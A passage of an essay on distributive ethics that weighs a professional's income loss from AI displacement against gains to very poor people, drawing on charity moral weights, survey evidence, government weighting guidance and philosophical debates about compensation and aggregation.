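A week or two of unemployment is enough to reverse the closest comparison. With *η* = 1.5, even a full year of unemployment, at 0.7 points, falls slightly short. It is far from enough when the worker's loss is compared with the gains of sixty people. The worker would have to lose 6.9 points, which would take a contented person almost to the bottom of the scale, or 58 points, which is more than the scale allows.

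These thresholds depend on how much a doubling of income raises life satisfaction. If it added only 0.1 points, every threshold would halve, and a year of unemployment would outweigh one poor person's gain even with *η* = 1.5. Comparisons between countries suggest a much stronger effect. Using a chart of such data, the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) found that someone at the global poverty line would need about 64 times her income, or six doublings, to report twice as much life satisfaction. If she starts at 4 out of 10, each doubling adds about 0.67 points, which would more than triple every threshold.

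Income also misses some of what the poor person gains. *Can Cash Transfers Save Lives?* (Walker, Shankar and colleagues, 2025) studied a Kenyan programme that gave about $1,000 each to more than 10,000 poor households, and found that it cut infant deaths by nearly half. The satisfaction people get from a job could not plausibly offset many infant deaths. Adding the harm of unemployment to the comparison while ignoring the health benefits of money would therefore bias it toward the professional.

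### Extra weight for the worse off

So far a unit of welfare has counted the same whoever gets it. Prioritarians would give the worse off extra weight even after allowing for the fact that a dollar does more for the poor. They add up not welfare itself but a function of it that flattens out as welfare rises:

*W* = *g*(*u*₁) + *g*(*u*₂) + … + *g*(*uₙ*)

Here *u*₁ to *u*ₙ are the welfare levels of the *n* people. One simple choice is *g*(*u*) = ln *u*, which makes a given percentage gain in welfare equally important for everyone.

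This requires a zero point for welfare, because a percentage gain can't be calculated without one. Suppose a person on $500 a year has zero welfare, so that *u* = ln(*c*/500). The poor person's welfare rises from 0.69 to 1.10, or 58 percent, while the professional's falls from 5.30 to 4.94, or 7 percent. After applying *g*, the gain is 6.6 times as important as the loss, compared with 1.1 times before. If the zero point is $100, the gain is only about 3 times as important. The prioritarian answer therefore depends on a judgement about how bad life is at very low incomes. With *η* = 1.5 and the zero point back at $500, applying *g* raises the ratio of gain to loss from 9.4 to about 24.

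Adding prioritarian weights to an *η* estimated from taxes risks counting moral concern for the worse off twice. A parliament may tax the rich more heavily because it believes they will miss the money less, or because it wants to favour the worse off for moral reasons, and the estimate probably includes some of both. The life-satisfaction estimate of about 1.3 is a better starting point for those weights because it is closer to a pure measure of how much good money does.

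Prioritarians also disagree about whether to consider a person's situation now or over a whole life. *Prioritarian analysis in health* (2021) takes the lifetime view to compare paying for cancer treatment in a low-income country out of patients' own pockets with paying for it through taxes. It finds that lifetime prioritarian analysis is sensitive to the income redistribution that public funding brings, unlike ordinary cost-benefit analysis. A professional dismissed at 50 has already had twenty-five good years, so the lifetime view gives her less priority than looking only at her first month without a salary would.

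### The weights charities use

A donor who wants to compare cash with malaria drugs needs to put income and health on one scale. Donors can do this with moral weights, which are the relative values given to different kinds of gain. GiveWell (2025), an American organisation that recommends charities, assigns a value of 1 to doubling one person's consumption for a year. On this scale, saving a five-year-old's life is worth 134, saving a forty-year-old's is worth 86, and preventing the loss of one healthy year to illness or disability is worth 2.3.

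If *η* = 1, doubling someone's income is equally valuable at every income level, and the professional's pay cut is a loss of about half a unit a year, or 7.7 units over fifteen years. Saving one five-year-old would then outweigh the pay cuts of 17 such professionals.

Coefficient Giving's *Cost-Effectiveness* gets similar results by a different method. It sets *η* at 1 and defines one unit as the benefit of giving a dollar to someone with an income of $50,000 a year. It values a healthy year of life at about 100,000 units, or two years of that person's income. Most studies find that people would give up between six months' and ten years' income for an extra healthy year, so the true figure could easily be several times higher or lower. The foundation previously used one year's income, but doubled it after reviewing the evidence.

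When Coefficient Giving estimated how much poor countries would lose from slow AI adoption, it equated 6.1 quadrillion of these units with 1.86 billion lives. That implies about 3.3 million units per life, the same as doubling about 95 people's incomes for a year. This value falls between GiveWell's weights for an adult and a young child, partly because Coefficient Giving adjusted its weights to stay close to GiveWell's.

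Under these weights, spending the $30,000 on health grants would do more good than giving it as cash. Coefficient Giving's *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) sets a minimum standard for health grants of one healthy year per $100. At that rate, the money would buy 300 healthy years, worth about 25 times as much as sixty gifts of $500. This comparison depends on the exchange rate between health and income, but that rate would have to overvalue health by a factor of about 25 for the cash gifts to do as much good.

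GiveWell says it is unhappy with its own weights and that they come from a series of ad hoc projects with no clear rationale. Until 2019 the weights reflected the personal values of its staff, who considered an adult's death much worse than a child's. The weights changed after poor people were asked about their own values.

### What people in Ghana and Kenya chose

GiveWell's *Research on Moral Weights* (2019) describes interviews that the research organisation IDinsight held that year with about 1,820 people in extreme poverty in Ghana and Kenya. Interviewers asked people to imagine a disease with a 20 in 1,000 chance of killing them or their child over ten years, and a medicine that would cut the chance to 15 in 1,000. They could pay in instalments, and on average they said they would pay $204 for a child under five. Two hundred such purchases would prevent one death, which values a child's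 life at about $41,000. IDinsight converted that into a moral weight of 143, roughly three times the weight GiveWell's staff had been using.

Interviewers also asked people to choose between two programmes for their community, one that saved more lives and one that gave $1,000 each to more families. The answers implied a weight of 318 for a young child. But 38 percent of people always chose to save the extra life, even when the alternative was $10 million in cash, so the average depends mostly on how one treats their answers. IDinsight's *Measuring people’s preferences* reports that people commonly explained the high values by saying that a child might achieve a great deal, or that life has inherent value that no amount of money could match.

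The medicine question relied on people understanding risks, but only about 34 percent could say which is larger, 1 in 100 or 2 in 1,000. In pilot interviews, making the imaginary medicine 30 times as effective only doubled what people would pay for it. If the final survey had asked about that more effective medicine, the estimated value of a life would have been about 15 times lower. Similar surveys in rich countries may well have the same weakness.

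IDinsight tried again in Kenya and India in 2025, giving people better explanations and more time to think. Its *Advancing the measurement of beneficiary preferences through updated methods* reports that the Kenyan answers were much the same as before, and that about a quarter of people would not give up a child's life for any number of cash transfers. Attributing all of this to confusion would be a mistake. If people as poor as the farmer keep saying that a child's life comes before money, donors have some reason to fund medicine first, whatever the exact weight.

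### Weights in government

*From Benefit-Cost Analysis to Social Welfare* explains that ordinary cost-benefit analysis measures each person's benefit by what that person would pay for it and adds up the results. This amounts to setting *η* at zero, and rich people's benefits count for more because they can pay more.

Britain's Green Book, the Treasury's manual for judging public spending, allows officials to adjust for income by multiplying a group's benefits by the ratio of national median income to the group's median income, raised to the power 1.3. For an income distribution like Britain's, Freeman and Groom calculate that a pound counts as £2.70 for the poorest fifth and £0.37 for the richest fifth. They recommend lowering the power to 1.25 and reporting a weighted result whenever a project affects rich and poor very differently. According to Civil Service World's *Shorter, better, fairer,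 stronger*, the Green Book's 2026 edition already puts more pressure on officials to use weights where relevant.

The British weights would favour a cleaner in Leeds over an accountant in London. They are of little use to officials assessing the effects on a farmer in Malawi, because they compare people with the British median. HM Treasury's *Discounting* (2026) warns that its related guidance on comparing costs and benefits over time may not suit aid projects, and refers officials to the Foreign Office for advice.

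The United States briefly had similar guidance. The Biden administration added weights to Circular A-4, the main instructions for analysing federal regulations, and the Trump administration rescinded them in 2025. Equitable Growth still recommends weighting, but with a maximum weight of 5 for the poorest and a minimum of 0.2 for the richest. It warns that without limits, critics could complain of a "tyranny of the poor", in which effects on everyone else hardly matter.

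Under those limits, a dollar could count at most 25 times as much for the farmer as for a rich American. His $500 gain could never outweigh a professional's $30,000 loss, since that would take a ratio above 60, but splitting $30,000 among sixty people like him would still be much better than giving it to the professional. The limits make some sense for American regulations, because few Americans live on less than $14,000 and a handful of extreme weights could otherwise determine the result. Applying them to the farmer would mean treating him as if he had about fourteen times his actual income.

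### Can anyone compare two people's welfare?

In 1932 the economist Lionel Robbins argued that no observation could show that one person gets more satisfaction from income than another. Economists still haven't solved this problem. Hammitt (2026), in *Judging Social Priority and the Marginal Utility of Income Among Individuals*, concludes that every method of estimating how much weight to give each person's gains and losses relies on strong assumptions, and that people have to choose the weights by judgement. Hammitt adds that older people should probably get smaller weights than younger people with the same income, partly because they have fewer years left. This would slightly reduce the weight given to a 50-year-old accountant's loss.

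The objection is serious when the loss and the gain are close in size. With *η* = 1, the professional's loss is larger than one poor person's gain if she is 14 percent more sensitive to changes in income, and nobody could rule that out. But for her loss to outweigh the gains of sixty poor people, she would have to be 68 times as sensitive as they are. Refusing to compare people doesn't avoid the problem, because someone still has to decide how to spend the money, and treating every dollar alike is also a judgement about how much each person's welfare counts.

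The poor person's $1,000 should be measured in purchasing power, like the poverty line. In a poor country, the same goods may cost only about $400 at the market exchange rate. An extra $500 of purchasing power would then cost a donor $200, so $30,000 would reach 150 people, not sixty. The opposite mistake would be to use the market-rate values, $400 and $600, as the poor person's incomes before and after the gain. This would make no difference with *η* = 1, but with *η* = 1.5 it would raise the ratio from 9.4 to about 15 because the formula would treat lower food prices as lower food consumption.

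Many people object most strongly to pricing a life in income, and comparing those prices directly does give badly misleading results. American regulators value preventing a death at more than $13 million, over 300 times the $41,000 from the survey in Ghana and Kenya. The gap mostly reflects how much money each group has, and doesn't mean that one American is worth 300 African children. The people surveyed consumed about $300 a year each, so $41,000 is about 140 years of their consumption, while $13 million is about 200 years of a typical American's pay. Relative to their own incomes, the two groups value life about equally. A weight like GiveWell's avoids the error because it measures the value of a life in doublings of income instead of dollars.

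### The accountant and the farmer

The same method can compare the accountant's and the farmer's losses. People who lose their jobs in mass layoffs lose an average of 1.4 to 2.8 years' pay. With *η* = 1, losing a small share of income lowers welfare by roughly the same number of units, so the accountant loses about 1.4 to 2.8 units, the same units as the 0.357 in the example. If her pay alone supports a household of three, the household's total loss is 4.2 to 8.4 units.

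In the International Monetary Fund scenario, AI raises incomes by about 4 percent. If that increase reaches the farmer ten years late, each person in his household loses about 0.04 units of welfare a year. The total for five people over ten years is about 1.5, discounted at the same 5 percent as the professional's earnings. Her household loses roughly three to six times as much welfare as his, though her dollar loss was 50 to 100 times his.

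With *η* = 1.5, his household's loss counts about four and a half times as much relative to hers, because she has more than twenty times his income. It comes to about 6.8, well within the range for her household. So the two losses could be about equal, or hers could be several times larger, before counting the non-monetary effects of unemployment on her. Although the farmer is poorer, his loss isn't necessarily larger, because he would gain so little from AI in this scenario.

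But many more people are in the farmer's position than in the accountant's. About 430 million people, or 86 million households of five, live in extreme poverty in rural sub-Saharan Africa. Even with *η* = 1, they would lose about 130 million units from a ten-year delay. America has roughly 1.6 million accountants, and if all of them lost their jobs in a slump, they would lose about 13 million units. If AI displaced tens of millions of professionals across the rich world, the totals could be close, but with AI that powerful, the farmer would probably also lose much more from a delay. Some philosophers deny that adding up small losses in this way can settle who comes first. A government also can't use these totals to decide how to divide its budget, because that depends on how much of each loss a dollar can prevent.

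The farmer's side of this calculation also includes only income. Under GiveWell's weights, a five-year-old's death is as bad as the delayed income of about sixty households like his. If waiting for better medicine led to one extra child's death for every sixty households over those ten years, it would do as much harm as the delay in their income.

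## Does losing what one had count for more than never having had it?

The welfare calculations adjust for income but otherwise count a dollar the accountant loses the same as a dollar the farmer never gets. Many people would object that losing something she already had gives the accountant a stronger claim than missing out on a gain would. If they are right, the calculations understate her claim.

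### Harming and failing to benefit

Most people think it is worse to harm someone than to fail to benefit them. They think, for example, that stealing $1,000 from a stranger is worse than declining to give a stranger $1,000. *Downward mobility and Rawlsian justice* (Persad, 2017) reports that the philosopher Aaron James applies a similar thought to trade. James finds it unfair to make one person $1,000 worse off merely so that another can have $1,500, and concludes that cutting a tariff needs a strong justification if it lowers some workers' wages. If the same is true of AI, replacing professionals could be wrong even if poor people gained more than the professionals lost.

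However, a firm may not harm an accountant by dismissing her. In *Killing, Letting Die, and Withdrawal of Aid* (1993), Jeff McMahan compares a boy who takes his finger out of a leaking dyke with someone who removes a lasting seal from a cracked pipe. The boy stops helping, while the other person causes the leak. A salary is more like the finger, because the firm has to provide it again every month. A firm that broke her contract or lied about its plans would harm her, but if it only stops buying her work, that is closer to ending a benefit.

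The rule against harming also does little to help a foundation decide how to spend $30,000. The foundation took nobody's job, so it would be giving a benefit whether it paid the accountant or the farmer. Whoever harmed the accountant may owe her compensation, but that doesn't give her first claim on other people's money.

### Plans, debts and the goods of work

A better argument for the accountant is that she has made long-term commitments based on her salary. Suppose her mortgage, her children's college fees and her insurance cost $45,000 a year. If her pay falls by 40 percent, from $83,680 to $50,000, what she has left after those bills, ignoring tax, falls by 87 percent, from $38,680 to $5,000. The farmer has plans too, but he can't have taken on long-term debt based on the benefits of a technology that has not reached him. The accountant can sell the house and her children will finish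 college, so this argument is strongest in the first few years.

She also loses things that money can't buy. Gheaus and Herzog, in *The goods of work (other than money!)*, name four: becoming excellent at something, contributing to society, sharing a project with colleagues, and winning recognition. A job can offer some of these without the others. A gravedigger who works alone, for example, contributes a great deal but has little company or praise. Gheaus and Herzog think these goods are a matter of justice because many people want them, money doesn't replace them, and full-time work leaves little time to find them elsewhere.

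John Danaher, a philosopher who welcomes automation, replies that people can find the same goods in hobbies and voluntary work. Scripter (2026) answers in *Is artificial intelligence a threat to meaningful work and living?* that meaning depends on a person's history, so other activities can't always make up for what she has lost. An accountant who joins a choir gains company and a skill, but nobody there relies on the judgement she spent twenty-five years acquiring. Scripter worries most about a period when many people have lost their work while others still have theirs. The German finding that unemployed people became more satisfied once they officially retired gives both sides some support. Part of the loss seems to come from being out of work when others expect you to work, but people can recover some of it without getting a job.

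The loss of the goods of work is a reason to help the accountant, but a weaker reason to give her money. If money can't replace colleagues or standing, helping her find other worthwhile work would be more useful than paying her more. Gheaus and Herzog accept that income may come first when resources are scarce, and their complaint about lost goods assumes a society rich enough to meet everyone's basic needs. They also observe that the worst-paid jobs often offer the fewest of these goods. After twenty-five years of skilled and respected work, the accountant has probably had more of them than most people ever will.

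### Did anyone promise her a career?

A legitimate expectation is one that others have some duty to respect, such as an employee's expectation of the pension she has earned. Philosophers disagree about whether the expectation of keeping one's career can qualify. John Rawls argued in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that economic inequalities are just only if they benefit the worst-off group as much as possible. In 1975 Allen Buchanan objected that a society run on this principle would have to change its rules whenever someone found a better way to help that group. People who had trained and borrowed under the old rules would lose money and also the ability to make long-term plans and carry them out.

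Nien-hê Hsieh gives the example of Betty, a medical student who borrows $100,000 and expects to repay it from a surgeon's salary. The government then creates a national health service that pays doctors much less. Hsieh thinks fairness requires that Betty at least be able to repay the loan. Persad disagrees, because if lower pay for doctors gets medicine to the poorest patients, protecting her salary would come at their expense. Persad also doubts that people need such guarantees in order to plan. Students still train as surgeons even though they may become disabled or have to care for a relative.

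Persad applies the same reasoning to truck drivers who lose their jobs to automated vehicles. Giving them preference in hiring would put them ahead of immigrants, recent graduates and people in worse-paid jobs, who may never have had work as good as theirs. This is a strong objection to special treatment for the accountant, since the 22-year-old who can't find a first job would be competing with her. But Persad's argument is about a just society, which guarantees everyone a decent minimum and a fair chance at other positions. An American accountant doesn't have that guarantee, and she can lose her health insurance along with her job.

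Brown's test in *A Theory of Legitimate Expectations* is more precise and doesn't require a just society. An expectation is legitimate if a public agency had taken on the job of deciding the matter and was responsible, whether deliberately or through negligence, for leading the person to expect a particular decision. In one of Brown's examples, Trafford Council in England knew for about a year that a woman was using its payments to employ her son as a carer, against its usual policy, then gave her four weeks' notice that the payments for his work would stop. An ombudsman found that by failing to warn them, the council had given mother and son a legitimate expectation.

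The accountant's career doesn't pass this test. The state licensed her, may have lent her money for her degree, and still lists her occupation as having a bright outlook, but it doesn't decide whether her firm employs her. Brown adds that people can't ordinarily blame a business for failing to warn them that it may change course. The accountant would have a stronger case about something the government controls, such as a state pension or a place on a retraining course that officials knew they were about to close.

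A more modest expectation is easier to defend. The philosopher Juha Räikkä accepts that institutions have to change their rules, but argues that people can reasonably expect them not to do so often and abruptly. Something similar might apply to work. If the accountant retrained as a payroll analyst and then as a compliance officer, and AI took over each job within two years, she could fairly complain that she couldn't plan her life. Someone who has to change occupation once has a much weaker complaint.

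### Her old income or time to adjust

Even a legitimate expectation doesn't always entitle someone to what she expected. Brown (2011), in *Justifying compensation for frustrated legitimate expectations*, looks for moral grounds for the European rules that can make public bodies pay damages. But Brown's later article also mentions lesser remedies, including help limiting the harm, priority for some other public benefit, an apology, and early warning.

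Green (2019), in *Who should get what when governments change the rules?*, rejects both full compensation and leaving people to bear their losses alone. Green thinks policy should mainly give people, such as coal workers who lose out from climate laws, the time and capacity to adapt. Parr (2022), in *Automation, unemployment, and insurance*, treats job loss to machines as an insurance problem, starting from people's own attitudes to that risk. Parr concludes that governments owe displaced workers retraining as well as unemployment benefit.

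Replacing the accountant's lost pay until she is 65 would cost the full $505,000. Replacing it for two years, while she retrains and reduces her fixed costs, would cost about $67,000. Two years of support deals with the commitments she made when she earned more, which are much of what distinguishes her from other people on $50,000. Once she has adjusted, it is hard to justify paying her a supplement that a colleague who has always earned $50,000 doesn't get. But retraining at 50 may fail, and then the support mostly postpones her difficulties.

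Some economists would offer even less compensation. Kaplow (1986), in *An Economic Analysis of Legal Transitions*, argues that uncertainty about government policy is in many respects like other uncertainty, which societies normally leave to markets. If people expect full compensation, they have less reason to save, insure themselves or leave a declining occupation. This argument is less convincing for an accountant whose skills may become obsolete, because hardly anyone sells insurance against that.

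### Loss aversion

Another argument for giving losses extra weight is psychological. In the eighteenth century Jeremy Bentham held that someone who loses what she expected to keep suffers a "pain of disappointment", and that lawmakers should give special weight to preventing it. Modern researchers use the term "loss aversion" for the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains.

In *Experimental Tests of the Endowment Effect and the Coase Theorem* (1990), Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler gave some people a mug and asked how much they would accept for it. The median answer was $7.12. Others, who had no mug, were offered a choice between a mug and money, and the median amount at which they preferred the money was $3.12. Both groups went home with either a mug or cash, so the main difference was that the first group already thought of the mug as theirs.

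Tversky and Kahneman estimated in 1992, from people's choices between gambles, that a loss counts about 2.25 times as much as an equal gain. If the same figure applied to welfare, a professional's $30,000 loss would matter about twice as much as a poor person's $500 gain with *η* = 1, instead of slightly less. With *η* = 1.5, the gain would still matter about four times as much as the loss. The figure would not change the better use of $30,000, because with *η* = 1, giving $500 each to sixty poor people would still do 30 times as much good as restoring the professional's pay, down from 68 times without the extra weight on losses.

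The multiplier probably does not belong in a moral calculation, because it measures how people choose, and they can be wrong about what will hurt them. *Loss Aversion Is an Affective Forecasting Error* (Kermer, Driver-Linn and colleagues, 2006) found that people expected losing a gamble to affect them more than winning it, but those who lost felt less bad than they had predicted. Larger losses may be different. *Money, Well-Being, and Loss Aversion* (Boyce, Wood and colleagues, 2013) found in British and German surveys that a fall in income reduced people's well-being more than an equal rise increased it.

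So losses probably hurt more than equal gains help, at least for a while. But when the accountant rates her life after losing her job, her answer already reflects that hurt, so multiplying the fall in her life satisfaction by 2.25 would count it twice.

### Birthplace and competition

The size of the accountant's loss depends on her starting point, which was an American salary. Milanovic (2015) estimates in *Global Inequality of Opportunity* that the country people live in accounts for more than half of the variation in incomes worldwide. The farmer may be as able and hard-working as the accountant, and might have had a similar salary to lose if he had been born in Ohio. People born in rich countries are already paid more, and giving priority to losses from a high starting point would favour them again by protecting that pay.

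*Individual Expectations and Climate Justice* (Meyer and Sanklecha 2011) discusses a similar case, in which people in rich countries expect to go on emitting far more greenhouse gas than their just share. It argues that they have good grounds for this expectation, but that the expectation is morally permissible only with major qualifications. An accountant can likewise have good grounds for expecting her salary to continue without having a claim to it that outranks the needs of poorer people. But she didn't choose her birthplace any more than they did, and she still has to pay a mortgage at American prices. Her luck in being born in a rich country is therefore a better argument against guaranteeing her salary than against helping her adjust when it stops.

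Competition and invention also destroy jobs, usually without wronging anyone. John Stuart Mill observed in *On Liberty* (1859) that whoever succeeds in an overcrowded profession benefits from other people's disappointment. He thought the losers had no right to protection unless the winner had used force or fraud. Persad imagines a fashion for fresh vegetables that puts canned-food workers out of work, and few people would think that diners owed them compensation. The accountant herself gained from software that did much of the work of bookkeepers, so if she has a right not to be displaced, they had the same right.

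Mill's argument assumes that competition benefits people in general. This is less plausible if AI displaces many workers at once and most of the gains go to the owners of models and chips for years, because the displaced workers are then harmed by progress before they share in its benefits. This is probably the accountant's strongest complaint, but it supports a claim to a share of the gains more than a claim to her old job. The farmer, who is waiting for the same gains, could make much the same claim.

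### Nye's argument about living standards

Nye (2020), in *Technological Displacement and the Duty to Increase Living Standards*, argues for helping displaced workers for reasons that depend less on what they used to have. Nye attributes decades of stagnant wages in rich countries largely to automation, and argues that left-wing, moderate and libertarian principles all require political action to raise workers' living standards. The options include a basic income, higher minimum wages and public investment in green jobs.

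The left-wing case relies on Rawls's principle of doing the most for the worst off, who include low-skilled workers competing for bad jobs. The moderate case is that governments may compel people to prevent enormous harm to others when this requires a relatively small sacrifice. Nye borrows the example of a woman who will drown in a hurricane unless someone takes a billionaire's yacht without permission. Taking the yacht seems justified even though it will cause a million dollars' worth of damage to the boat, and Nye thinks taxing top earners to protect workers from serious hardship is justified too.

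Libertarians are harder to persuade, because they think people are entitled to whatever they acquire without force or fraud. Nye replies that most property has force or fraud somewhere in its history, and that workers' taxes paid for much AI research. Nye also uses John Locke's condition that someone who claims an unowned resource must leave enough, and as good, for others. On Nye's reading, the high earners who have gained most from AI can't justly keep all they have while other people lack the means to escape destitution.

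These arguments are persuasive for a warehouse worker who can't pay an emergency bill, but much weaker for an accountant who now earns $50,000. Most of them depend on how badly off people are, and hardly at all on how much they have lost. The argument from public research funding might support the accountant's claim, since she paid taxes too, but it would also support every other taxpayer's.

The yacht example in fact suggests helping the farmer first, because his needs are greater and cheaper to meet. Nye accepts that the world's poorest people may be among those most harmed, but argues that if workers in rich countries were better off, they would be less inclined to elect right-wing governments that neglect climate change, which threatens poor countries most. Even if this is correct, helping those workers is a very indirect way to help a farmer in Malawi.

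### Contentment among the poor

Distress is easier to notice in someone who has just lost a career than in someone who has always been poor. In *Commodities and Capabilities* (1985), Amartya Sen describes a 1944 survey near Calcutta, taken the year after the Bengal famine, that asked widows and widowers about their health. Of the widowers, 48.5 percent said they were ill or in indifferent health, compared with 2.5 percent of the widows, although widows there tended to be more deprived. Sen concludes that people with little hope of improvement often learn to want only what they can get.

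Philosophers call such wants adaptive preferences. Martha Nussbaum gives another example in *Women and Human Development* (2000). She met women in a dry part of Andhra Pradesh, India, who were severely malnourished and had no reliable clean water. They had apparently felt no anger about this until a government programme encouraged them to expect better.

The accountant has adapted too, but to a comfortable life. She may be distressed by an income that would make the farmer's family rich, while he says he can't complain. If donors gave money in proportion to distress, they would favour people with high expectations. Sen and Nussbaum would instead ask what each person can do, such as eat enough, learn to read and live to old age. By that standard the farmer's need is much greater, even if he seems calmer.

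Poor people don't adapt completely to poverty. In recent Gallup surveys, Malawians rated their lives at around 3.4 out of 10 on average and Americans at nearly 7. Life-satisfaction data therefore capture a good part of the difference in welfare between them, though they may understate it.

The idea of adaptive preferences is also easy to misuse, because it gives outsiders an excuse to ignore what poor people say. A woman who would rather have a cow than a literacy class may understand her situation better than the charity offering the class. The people in Ghana and Kenya who valued a child's life so highly were not asking for little. Donors should usually believe poor people who say they want something, but shouldn't conclude that those who say they are content need nothing.

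### Losses among the poor

The division between people who lose something and people who never had it doesn't exactly match the division between rich and poor. If losses deserve extra weight, so does the loss of a call-centre worker in Manila whose job goes to AI, and she may have school fees to pay and parents who live on her wages.

People who depend on aid can suffer even worse losses. When the Trump administration froze foreign aid in January 2025, the American programme PEPFAR was supporting HIV treatment for about 20 million people, mostly in Africa. The administration issued a waiver for treatment within two weeks, but some clinics had already closed or sent staff home. HIV patients need their drugs for life, and an interruption can make them seriously ill.

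These patients seem to come closer to passing Brown's test than the accountant does. A government agency controlled the funding and had spent years encouraging people to start treatment and stay on it. Brown is mainly concerned with how a state's agencies treat people at home, so applying the test to patients abroad takes a further argument. The American government could also reply that Congress approved the money only for limited periods. But the patients got almost no warning, and giving warning is one of the least demanding remedies Brown considers.

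AI did not cause the freeze, but a government looking for money to retrain professionals might well take it from foreign aid. If it closed an HIV clinic to free up that money, it would be withdrawing care that patients already had and had planned their lives around. Anyone who thinks the accountant's firm harms her by ending her salary would have to say that the government harms those patients too.

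## Must the worst off come first, whatever the numbers?

Suppose a government closes an HIV clinic and spends the money on retraining thousands of professionals, and several patients die as a result. If enough of the professionals find better jobs, their total gain in welfare will exceed the patients' loss. Many people think that no number of better salaries could justify those deaths. But a government that never accepted a death for the sake of lesser benefits would have to spend almost everything on hospitals and road safety, which hardly anyone wants.

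Philosophers call adding up different people's gains and losses "aggregation". T. M. Scanlon proposed an alternative, contractualism, in *Contractualism and Utilitarianism* (1982). It holds that an act is wrong if people could reasonably reject any principle that allowed it. To test a principle, Scanlon compares what it would do to one person with what the alternative would do to another, a method called pairwise comparison. The strongest objection usually comes from whoever would end up worst off, but its strength also depends on how badly off that person would be in absolute terms and how much the alternative would help them.

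In Scanlon's best-known example, which Bertram (2006) quotes in full in *Philosophers and the World Cup*, electrical equipment has fallen on Jones's arm in a television station and is giving him extremely painful shocks. Rescuing him means interrupting a World Cup match for fifteen minutes. Scanlon thinks the station should rescue him however many people are watching, because no viewer would lose anything comparable to what Jones is suffering. Bertram, writing during that year's tournament, doubted that most people would agree.

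Strict pairwise comparison has implausible results when the smaller benefits are still large. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit in which a woman called Blue and a million other people will all die at 30. One treatment would let Blue live to 70, and another would let everyone, including Blue, live to 35. Blue could gain forty years and nobody else more than five, so pairwise comparison favours treating Blue alone. Parfit thought this conclusion was clearly false. Pairwise comparison also implies that a donor should spend $50,000 sending one poor child to university abroad rather than give $500 each to a hundred equally poor families.

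Scanlon (2025), in *Contractualism and Intuitionism*, now calls the ban on adding up different people's claims a mistake. If one person is stranded on one rock and five on another, the one person's claim cancels an equal claim among the five, and the four remaining claims are the reason to save the five. This works only when everyone stands to lose the same thing. Comparing deaths with lost careers would require saying how many lost careers balance one death, and Scanlon knows of no satisfactory general way to do that.

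### Taurek and the coin

Taurek (1977), in *Should the Numbers Count?*, rejects adding up losses across people, even when each person's loss is equal. He observes that many people's headaches never add up to anyone having a migraine. In his main example, someone owns a drug that could save either David, who needs all of it, or five strangers, who need a fifth each. Most people would save the five because they think five deaths are worse than one. Taurek has David ask, "Worse for whom?" David's own death is the worse outcome for him, and none of the five would lose more than one life. If Taurek cared equally about all six, he would toss a coin to give each an even chance, even if fifty people needed the drug instead of five.

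The accountant's loss is smaller than a child's death, so flipping a coin would not obviously be fair to the child. But Taurek argues that if a man may save his own arm rather than a stranger's life, as most people think, then someone else with no special duty to either of them may also save his arm. By this reasoning, an accountant's friend may spend money on saving her career even if a stranger's child then dies.

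Parfit (1978), in *Innumerate Ethics*, asks whether there is a difference between the man and the person helping him. The difference seems obvious, since the man would lose his own arm and the helper would lose nothing. Similarly, the accountant may be entitled to keep her career even if that leaves a stranger worse off, but a foundation can't use her excuse because it has no career to lose.

### Which smaller losses count

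In *How should we aggregate competing claims?*, Voorhoeve (2014) tries to keep what is attractive about both approaches. Many people would save a large number from being permanently bedridden before saving one person from death, but would save that one person before sparing any number of people a very minor harm. Voorhoeve's principle is a form of limited aggregation, the view that many smaller claims can outweigh a grave one only if each is serious enough compared with it.

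Under the principle, everyone whose welfare is at stake has a claim to be helped, which is stronger the more they would gain from help and the worse off they would otherwise be. A claim counts only if it is strong enough compared with the strongest claim on the other side. The decision-maker then adds up the claims that count on each side, weighted by strength, and helps the side with the larger total.

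In *Why One Should Count only Claims with which One Can Sympathize*, Voorhoeve (2015) argues that a smaller claim counts against a stranger's larger one if and only if the person with the smaller claim would be morally permitted to put her own interest first. She may use her own resources to avoid becoming paraplegic, even if a stranger dies as a result, but not to avoid a headache. On this view, preventing enough cases of paraplegia can outweigh preventing a death, but preventing any number of headaches cannot.

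The paper also reports a survey of 532 people, mostly philosophy students and subscribers to a philosophy mailing list. About 64 percent agreed with both of these verdicts. Another 31 percent would save the life however many cases of paraplegia they could prevent instead. Only about 5 percent were willing to add up every harm and accept that enough headaches could outweigh a death. The respondents were not typical members of the public.

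Scanlon now also thinks that reasons add up only when they are relevant, and that their relevance depends on the decision as well as the size of the loss. A television company scheduling routine maintenance should consider how many viewers it will interrupt, even though interrupting those same viewers doesn't count against Jones's pain. Similarly, a government choosing between two retraining schemes should consider how many careers each would save, whether or not any number of careers could outweigh a child's death.

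Limited aggregation has a technical problem that could affect real budgets. Tomlin (2017), in *On Limited Aggregation*, argues that Voorhoeve's principle breaks plausible rules of consistency. Suppose one programme would save ten careers and another would spare 5,000 people an extra five weeks of looking for work. Five weeks is serious enough to count against a career, and the principle favours the 5,000. Now suppose each programme would also save one child's life. Five weeks of job search is too minor to count against a child's death, so those claims are ignored, while the careers may still count. The principle then favours the ten careers, although the same benefit was added to both programmes.

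Mann's *The relevance view* defends the approach against Tomlin's criticisms. Voorhoeve's 2015 paper avoids such cases by assuming the claims on each side are either all relevant or all irrelevant. Most government budgets don't meet that condition, because they mix lives, livelihoods and small conveniences.

### One child and a million careers

Suppose we must choose between treating a five-year-old who would otherwise die of malaria and protecting a professional who would otherwise lose a $100,000 job at 50 and earn $70,000 a year for the next fifteen years. Under GiveWell's weights, the child's death counts as 134 units and the lost pay as 7.7. If we simply add up welfare, saving the child outweighs protecting 17 such careers but not 18. Someone who multiplied the child's claim by 100, out of concern for the worst off, would save the child until about 1,740 careers were at stake.

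| Method | One career | A thousand careers | A million careers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding up welfare | Child | Careers | Careers |
| Adding up, with the child's claim multiplied by 100 | Child | Child | Careers |
| Strict pairwise comparison | Child | Child | Child |
| Limited aggregation, if a career is relevant to a death | Child | Careers | Careers |
| Limited aggregation, if a career is not relevant | Child | Child | Child |

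Strict pairwise comparison gives the same verdict for a million professionals as for one, because none of the million loses more than the one did. Taurek wouldn't change his answer either, though he might let a private donor choose the career even when only one is at stake. Under limited aggregation, the verdict can change only if a professional could permissibly keep her career when giving it up would save a stranger's child. Even then, it might take many more than eighteen careers, because Voorhoeve also gives extra weight to the worse off.

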